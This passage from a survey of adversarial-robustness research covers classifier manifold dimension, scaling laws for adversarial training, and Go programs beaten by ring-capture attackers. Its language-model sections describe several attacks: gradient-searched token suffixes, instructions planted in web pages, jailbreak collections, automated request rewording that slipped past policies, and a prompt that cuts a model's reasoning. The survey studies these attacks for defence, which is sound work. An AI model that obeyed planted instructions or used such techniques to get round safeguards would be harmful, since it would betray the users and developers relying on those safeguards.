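Each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 3.

This formula gives the 3,060 dimensions mentioned earlier for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives the earlier figure of 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. The images from the network's manifold look like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave similar results. Its manifolds for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each had more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions.

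A set with more dimensions tends to be closer to everything else. Salvatore and colleagues show this for an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*. Its average squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where *R* is a kind of average radius. In each direction that the ellipsoid lacks, the random image and the ellipsoid differ by a random amount whose square averages 1/6, which gives the first term. The second term is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions it does have. In a simulation with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

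The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Manifolds in the most robust had about 250 dimensions on average. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and some images sampled from them were recognisable animals. The researchers argue that no network can be robust until its manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts do.

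### Is low dimension a prerequisite?

The correlation is striking, but it doesn't establish that claim. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard, and it might produce both robustness and low dimension without one causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks whose defences hide the gradient, because these are hard to sample.

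Part of the correlation may come from the sampling method. The search starts from noise and stops at the first image above 90%. On an easily fooled network, it stops after a tiny change, so the sample is still almost entirely noise, which varies in every direction. A dimension near 3,072 then mostly measures how easily the network is fooled.

The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the photographs they classify correctly. Many of those photographs therefore fall outside the robust network's own manifold, so the comparison partly measures how confident each network tends to be.

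The numbers from the ellipsoid also don't fit the claim very well. The first term of the formula is about 509 at 20 dimensions and 470 at 250, so after taking square roots, going from 250 dimensions to 20 would increase the distance by only about 4%. The most robust networks should therefore already be nearly as safe as possible, yet attackers still fool them on roughly a quarter of images. An attack within 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7, but even the ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is about 7 away. The model predicts whether robustness should rise or fall with dimension, but it doesn't reproduce the weakness it is meant to explain.

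Networks can also gain considerable robustness while the dimension is still high. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy, although none of its ten manifolds had fewer than about 1,400 dimensions. The figure of 10 or 20 dimensions comes from photographs in a data set. People also recognise cats in drawings and through heavy noise, so the manifold of everything they would call a cat must be larger, and nobody has measured it.

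An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), even found a trend in the opposite direction. It measured the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a chosen class. To do this, it cut through image space with random flat slices and searched each slice for an image in the set. In a room, a straight line usually hits a large sheet but misses another line. Likewise, if even slices with few dimensions contain an image from the set, the set must have many dimensions.

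They also found that ordinary networks had class manifolds with more than 3,000 dimensions. But the dimension rose with more training data and with wider networks, and it was higher in networks that coped better with random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. Fort and colleagues concluded that better and more robust models have manifolds with more dimensions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one.

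Both findings could be true, because Fort and colleagues didn't test accuracy under attack and used a different measure and confidence threshold. Perhaps better training spreads a class through more of image space, and adversarial training then shrinks the region it occupies. Even so, the 2022 result rules out a general law linking low dimension to every kind of robustness.

Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks raised accuracy and lowered the dimension, without any adversarial training. A better experiment would test whether these combined networks are harder to attack. If dimension is a cause of vulnerability, they should be, and larger combinations should be harder still. Neither paper reports this test.

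There does seem to be good evidence for the weaker claim that the most robust networks are much less likely than ordinary ones to confidently classify noise as a cat. That makes the dimension a useful check on a new defence. It also suggests training networks to be confident only on inputs that resemble natural ones, though a defender would still have to specify what counts as resembling them.

### How the explanations fit together

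These explanations mostly describe different things. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, superposition is how a network stores what it has learned, and the perceptual manifold is the set of inputs the network accepts. A network that relied on thousands of faint patterns and stored them with overlaps could well accept noise as an image of a cat.

The two explanations predict different results for a network with unlimited room. If the data contain fragile patterns that improve accuracy, a larger network would still use them. In the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, for example, a single unit that adds up the weak features is vulnerable even though it has nothing to store in superposition. If superposition is the main cause, enough room should remove the vulnerability, as it did in the evidence-counting task. However, that task had no useful but fragile patterns to learn,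 so it can't show what would happen with photographs.

Gorton and Lewis think the perturbations in the experiment with mislabelled images teach a new network something useful because they contain interfering mixtures of features that help with classification. Stevinson and colleagues likewise think that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its direction. Neither the experiment nor the transfer of attacks between networks shows whether these accounts or the original one is right. Crawford and colleagues treat transfer as a sign that an attack manipulates features of the data, but in the evidence-counting task, attacks transferred 98% of the time because the networks had the same overlaps. When the overlaps differed, attacks rarely transferred, so by that test they would have counted as bugs.

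Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why the entire manifold shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stopped responding to faint patterns would probably become confident only when the input contained a visible shape, and that alone could lower the manifold's dimension.

These three explanations help describe robust networks, but none has led to a defence that matches adversarial training at the usual limit. Training on the data set of robust features came closest to a direct test, and it failed at 8/255. Sharpness-aware minimization removes many bugs but leaves the fragile features in place. No one has a method for controlling superposition in a full-size network, and the 18-network study didn't try to train a network for low dimension.

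On this evidence, a breakthrough would have to let designers directly control which features a network uses and how it stores them. Researchers would also have to show that changing these alone makes a full-size network robust to attacks absent from its training.

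## Experiments on whether scale, search and more training are enough

Larger models, more training and more computation per answer have made machine learning systems better at most other things, and they might eventually make these systems robust without a new idea. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, language models and programs that play Go far better than any person.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

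A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) derived scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They describe these laws as the first of their kind, although Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had published laws from a smaller study four months earlier.

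CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so Bartoldson's team used image generators to produce up to 100 million new pictures at each of several levels of quality. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million of these pictures. With rare exceptions, a network saw each picture only once. Their main formula predicts the loss *L*, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images:

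$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. *F* is the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, which is 0 for a perfect generator. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. The third term is the minimum loss, which only better images can lower. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images left out of the fitting. It worked poorly for the worst images, which needed a more complicated version.

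According to the formula, someone with ten times the computation should make both the network and the data set about three times larger. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters whose robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher than that of a leading network of 267 million parameters trained with the same computation. Their best network, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

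Even with unlimited perfect training images, the formula gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%. People scored about the same in the team's small test, apparently because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Reaching human level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the best network used. The team estimates that this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

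The 10³⁰ figure is a rough estimate because it extrapolates across nine powers of ten. The two versions of the formula put the floor on the loss at 0.48 and 0.52 for perfect images. At 10²⁵ operations, they predict losses of 0.53 and 0.56. The two floors therefore differ by about as much as the loss could still fall with more computation. The constants also apply to one family of networks and one training method, and a better method would have different constants. The plateau is therefore a forecast for current methods. Bartoldson's team draws much the same conclusion and calls for more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

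Scores on the public leaderboard have been rising more slowly. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44% robust accuracy there. In an early version of the RobustBench table, a network from October 2020 led with 65.87%, a gain of 22 points in three years. The top score in Bunzel's collection, which runs to 2024, is 75.28%, only about nine points higher after four more years.

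Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close to that score with a different network design, the vision transformer. Their best network had 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. Much of this came from scale:

| Network | Training length (epochs) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 71.31% |
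| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Generated data made a much bigger difference. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer on the original photographs alone, it had 56.85% robust accuracy against a slightly weaker attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, it had 73.77%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other designs might gain less. Still, the 17-point gain is good evidence for Schmidt and colleagues' view that robust training has too few examples.

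Adding more data also has diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that each doubling of the data set raised certified accuracy by less than the one before. This may be partly because generated images are worse than real ones, and partly because the networks stayed the same size while the data grew.

Scale may help more on larger photographs, where researchers have used less of it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on some five billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work. This agrees with the universal law of robustness, under which small models can't be robust. But the network still got 29% of the attacked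 images wrong, at half the limit usually used for CIFAR-10.

### When attackers can spend more too

These image studies increase the defender's resources but keep the attack much the same, while real attackers can buy more computation too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of added resources on both attack and defense. The work was done at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the claim that machine learning systems are exploitable by default.

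The experiments used language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because classification makes it clear whether an attack has worked. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements for these tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats.

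Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The larger models needed fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required much more.

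Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs, and how that amount grows as the defender does more adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship had a slope of less than 1 for every model size, which means that when the defender doubles their computation, the attacker can less than double theirs and still succeed as often. An attacker who matches each doubling will therefore succeed more and more often.

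The same data show a more hopeful trend. With larger models, the whole line moved in the defender's favour, so the same amount of adversarial training forced the attacker to use more compute. If this continues, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. It is very uncertain whether it will, since some language models are now nearly a hundred times larger than the largest Pythia model in the study. The slope also compares how fast each side's compute grows, not the total each side uses. The defender trains the model once, while this attacker had to work on each input separately.

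The study's most useful result is probably about attacks that the defender did not train on. Models trained against the main attack also resisted a weaker one that chooses its tokens differently. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. But no model of any size resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning, even though all these attacks would look like the same trick to a person.

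### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use the extra computation when the model answers. Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they reply, and the developer can make that chain longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried this as a defence for two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

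In the simplest test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with worked examples that gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

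The "seven times" attack was an exception when the model did very little reasoning. More reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to produce the attacker's answer at all.

Longer reasoning also helped in more realistic settings:

- **Web pages.** The researchers planted instructions in a page that the model had to read to answer a question. With enough reasoning, the success rate fell to zero in most settings.
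- **Known jailbreaks.** They combined 35 published jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests and scored the model on its worst responses. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.
- **Altered photographs.** Accuracy rose on images with changes of up to 16/255. But other researchers had made these images to fool Google's Bard, so this says little about an attack aimed at the OpenAI model.

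The hardest test gave the attacker access to the model's internals, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have. The researchers replaced the attacker's words with arbitrary lists of numbers, which they optimized by following the gradient. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but with enough of these lists, the attack remained quite effective at every level of reasoning they tried.

Longer reasoning did not help against a program that kept rewording harmful requests. The program had up to 25 attempts, with feedback after each failure, and usually succeeded within a few. Often it just removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information. Zaremba's team blames the scoring, because an answer could help with the original request, and so count as a success, while still complying with OpenAI's policies. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also shows that more reasoning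 does not fix loopholes in the policies the model applies. The team compares the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, close to 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so much of the difference between neighbouring levels could be chance. When the testers tried attacks from the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This is a real improvement, but a determined person can easily make 23 attempts.

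An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba's team found a prompt that made the model reason less, which left it open to other attacks. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could at least detect this attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller, openly available models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust when they reason for longer, assuming attackers can't see the reasoning. If attackers can see it, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust, probably because every extra passage is another chance to write something harmful. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves this, since attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

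*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps a model resist attacks most when the attacked input resembles its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from reasoning. As this explanation predicts, less robust models also began to benefit once the researchers weakened the attack. If the explanation is right, longer reasoning amplifies the robustness a model got from training but can't replace it.

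### How much search protects a Go program

Go is a good test of extra computation because its rules have no loopholes like those that defeated the OpenAI models. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

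For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not access the network's weights. It started by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

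The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. Training took 2,223 days of work by a single graphics chip, or 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The attacker's results against the ordinary version of KataGo depended on how much KataGo searched:

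| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker loses to amateurs at ordinary Go. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

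More search clearly makes KataGo harder to beat, but a modest improvement takes a very large amount of it. With about 2,400 times as much search, KataGo's win rate rose from under 3% to 28%, though with only 50 games the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 42%. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The improvement is probably limited because KataGo's network also guides its search. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the search will spend little time on the moves that capture it. This fits the idea that computation at the time of answering mostly builds on what the network has already learned.

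### Three ways to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the attacker for another 1,155 chip-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

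In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. They also tested two other defences, and trained new attackers against each of the three once it was finished.

The extra training on ring positions did not protect KataGo from new attackers. An updated attacker went from winning no games to winning 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. KataGo's developer added examples of the latest attacks to the training, but another ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A further attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally take one back. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched more.

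The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. After each round, KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had met, as long as it used some search. But the last attacker, trained against the final version, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

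However, that new attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original ring attacker had beaten the original KataGo almost every time at that level of search. Combining adversarial training with search worked much better against the new attacker than either did alone.

The third defence was a new network design. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might fail to recognise a large ring as one connected group. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng's team trained one to roughly the level of the best human players, but a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The team also mentions another group's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

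Convolution is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng's team suspects the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. A program that misjudges rings will not exploit the mistake when a copy of itself builds one.

### Fixing known attacks and preventing new ones

The ring attacks differ mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. A person who has learned to watch for rings can handle all of them about equally well. KataGo's network learned nothing that general from its training, and each new variation could beat it again.

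Stopping a known attack takes relatively little computation. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. That ratio roughly measures the advantage Goodfellow saw in moving second. But once a developer releases a program that no longer changes, the attacker moves last.

The 18-to-1 ratio would favour defenders if there were few enough kinds of attack to find them all before release. Tseng's team thinks this might be possible in Go, with faster ways of producing varied attacks or with training against a large population of different opponents. They also suggest programs that keep updating while an attacker probes them, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target. Wang's team thinks that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. This has some support, because their attacker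 needed more computation for each win after the first repair than before it. But nine rounds did not exhaust even the ring attacks, which are just one family in a game with exact rules and a small choice of moves. Language models accept almost any text, so attackers have far more variations to try.

The best evidence in favour of scale is that larger language models were more robust when the attacker moved the added tokens a short distance. If the distance they can handle keeps growing with model size, future models might need training on only a few attacks of each kind. On the present evidence, more scale could plausibly make many attacks take too many resources to be worthwhile, which would meet the standard under which developers only have to prevent catastrophes. Scale looks much less likely to produce a model that makes no errors, even on CIFAR-10.

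A breakthrough would need to let a system trained on a few examples of an attack resist the whole family of similar attacks, and unfamiliar families too. The effort required of attackers would then rise faster than the effort required of defenders.

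## Comparison with humans and animals

People easily recognise the altered panda. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue that if the brain resists adversarial examples, a mechanism for doing so must exist, and engineers could look for it. Long before any program could recognise objects, researchers similarly expected that it was possible because brains do it. But if attackers can fool the brain too, the paper suggests, researchers should perhaps spend less effort on robust models and more on systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not robust.

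### Do attacks on networks fool people?

Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues designed image changes to fool ten image networks at once, hoping that changes that fooled many networks would also affect people. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were visible, altering pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, but someone with time to look would normally still see the original animal.

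Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the researchers also added each perturbation to the picture upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same but almost never fooled the networks. In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on those with upside-down noise. A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reported error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked pictures than on pictures with upside-down noise. With unlimited time, 50 other people still made slightly more errors on the attacked cats and dogs (13.5% against 8.9%), though changes this large may hide important parts of the picture.

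Veerabadran and colleagues then used changes of only 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of three experiments had almost 400 participants, who saw two altered copies of the same photograph. In one experiment, for example, they might see an omelette with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. At 2 steps, people picked the copy altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the attack picked that copy 85.3% of the time.

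The shift was tiny but reliable, and it reversed when people had to choose the copy that looked more like a truck. This effect supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real patterns, since a quirk of one network shouldn't influence people. But when people only had to name what a picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often guess how a network would label strange images, including ones that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers,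 agreement between people and networks fell to near chance.

### Changes made with robust networks

Attacks made with adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes to the pictures had a Euclidean length of up to 30, equivalent at this picture size to changing every value by about 20 steps.

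Changes made with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. After changes made with a robust network, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

These people may not have made a mistake, because the picture may really have come to show another animal. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, point out that when changes can have a length above 20, anyone can "fool" people by pasting a small object into the picture. Gaziv and colleagues also found that viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, as one would expect if the pictures really had changed. However, blending in a photograph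 of the target animal had no effect even at a length of 30, while the robust network's changes began to work at about 9, so the network had at least found a way to redraw one animal as another with a remarkably small change.

### Recordings from a monkey

Guo and colleagues avoided the question of the right label by measuring neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Each day they showed the monkey clean and altered pictures, fitted a network to predict how each site would respond, and attacked that network to make the next day's pictures. They measured the sensitivity of a site as

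$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where *r* is the site's response to a picture *x*, δ is a change of length at most ε, and σ is how much the response normally varies from picture to picture.

Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true difference between the adversarially trained networks and the monkey is probably larger, because the researchers attacked the networks with exact gradients and the monkey with only an approximate model.

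The sites reacted even to changes of length 1, which are smaller than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. People asked to spot such changes were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. At length 10, altered pictures from a site's least preferred category, such as dogs, made it fire at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from its most preferred category.

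Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why vision seems stable even though its neurons are easy to disturb. People's recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle changes to natural images can push a whole population of neurons in this area in a chosen direction, which makes correction within the area seem less likely. But disturbing neurons doesn't necessarily cause a recognition error. Errors can also occur when units are steady, since the robust networks in the comparison have even steadier units than the monkey, and attackers can still fool networks of this kind.

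### What happens to the usual benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether attacked images still match their original labels, using the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, each labelled all of them. The people chose the original label for about 64% of the images on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

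The team called an image invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one person who felt confident, gave the original label. There were 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The others no longer showed anything clearly.

About 7% of the test images have no fair answer once this attack has altered them, so a model that scored 100% would be disagreeing with people on those images. This lowers the highest score worth aiming for. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves the network still about 17 points behind.

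It also weakens the case that classes of photographs are well separated, because a change within the limit sometimes alters what people see in pictures this small.

Removing the invalid images once won't fix the benchmark, because the attack produces different images for each network. The problem should also get worse as networks improve. If a network saw exactly as people do, only images that people also misread could fool it, and the benchmark would count all of them against it. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks that produce only valid images, but that would require a way to check validity without asking people each time.

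The 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness, because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network. People might do worse against an attack aimed at them.

### Robust networks don't yet see as people do

If robust networks fail on some of the same images as people, they might be learning to see in the same way. Human brain scans provide some evidence for this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models respond to tiny changes along brain-like directions, while ordinary models don't.

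In a harder test, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of four robust classifiers to give different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Then 60 people chose between the same two answers. The four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

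That result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two classifiers always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given person and the average over all four has to be 50%. The more informative comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Most of the pictures therefore showed something people could recognize, and the robust classifiers often missed it.

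Adversarial training had not prepared the classifiers for these pictures, because the pictures are not small changes to a photograph. Networks can also make the opposite error, keeping the same answer after a large change that a person would notice. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with this second error. The high-dimensional classes that Salvatore and colleagues measured are a related mismatch between networks and people.

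### What might make human vision robust

Human robustness may come from the way people look at things. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of its view and keeps moving, so the brain combines many slightly different glimpses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this with a defence that classifies an image at several resolutions. But repeated glances can't be the whole explanation, because the people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had a single glance of a fifth of a second and still ignored the changes made with an ordinary network.

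Another candidate is feedback. In the networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked, signals travel only forwards, whereas the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. Feedback takes time, which could explain why the attacks worked better on people who saw the pictures only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues also give a less encouraging explanation, which is that people with time to look may be just as vulnerable, but to different attacks that can't be found using a network without feedback. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

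Human visual experience is also much richer than a set of labelled photographs, because people see a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for many purposes besides naming things. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became more robust with more training data, with several tasks to learn at once, or with explicit information about depth and separate objects. Richer experience is probably the easiest explanation to act on, though the experiments on scale suggest that more data of the usual kind won't be enough.

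Finally, people may seem robust mainly because nobody can compute gradients through a brain. The monkey experiment supports this, because the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the fitted network became a better model of the monkey's neurons. An attacker with a complete model of someone's visual system might find changes with much larger effects. Nobody has yet attacked human vision with full knowledge of how it works, so, as with a new defence, its survival so far does not show that it is robust.

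### Designs borrowed from the brain

Several groups have built parts of the visual system into networks. In 2020 Dapello and colleagues placed a simulated primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, in front of an ordinary image network and reported better robustness. Much of the benefit of such designs seems to come from randomness. Neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes adding similar noise to a network's responses as surprisingly effective. The noise makes the network's internal responses to clean and attacked images overlap, so the attack is less able to change the network's output. But too much overlap lowers performance on clean inputs. Adding noise also made networks that process sound more robust.

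*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) uses another idea from neuroscience. Its method needs no attacked images for training, so the protection doesn't depend on guessing the attack. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) again argues for adding noise, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) attributes robust perception to direct electrical links between cells in the retina.

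Adding noise as a defence can make a network look more robust than it is, because the noise makes the gradient unreliable and a standard attack may then fail. An attacker who knows about the noise can get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. On the public leaderboard, which tests every entry against the same strong attacks, designs borrowed from the brain haven't replaced adversarial training. Copying one feature of the brain may not be enough if human robustness depends on several working together.

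Adversarial training may be the most successful way so far to produce brain-like vision, although it wasn't designed for that. Of the networks Guo and colleagues compared, an adversarially trained one best predicted the activity of their monkey's neurons. Gaziv and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean people acquire their robustness in the same way.

### People are hard to fool with pixels and easy to fool otherwise

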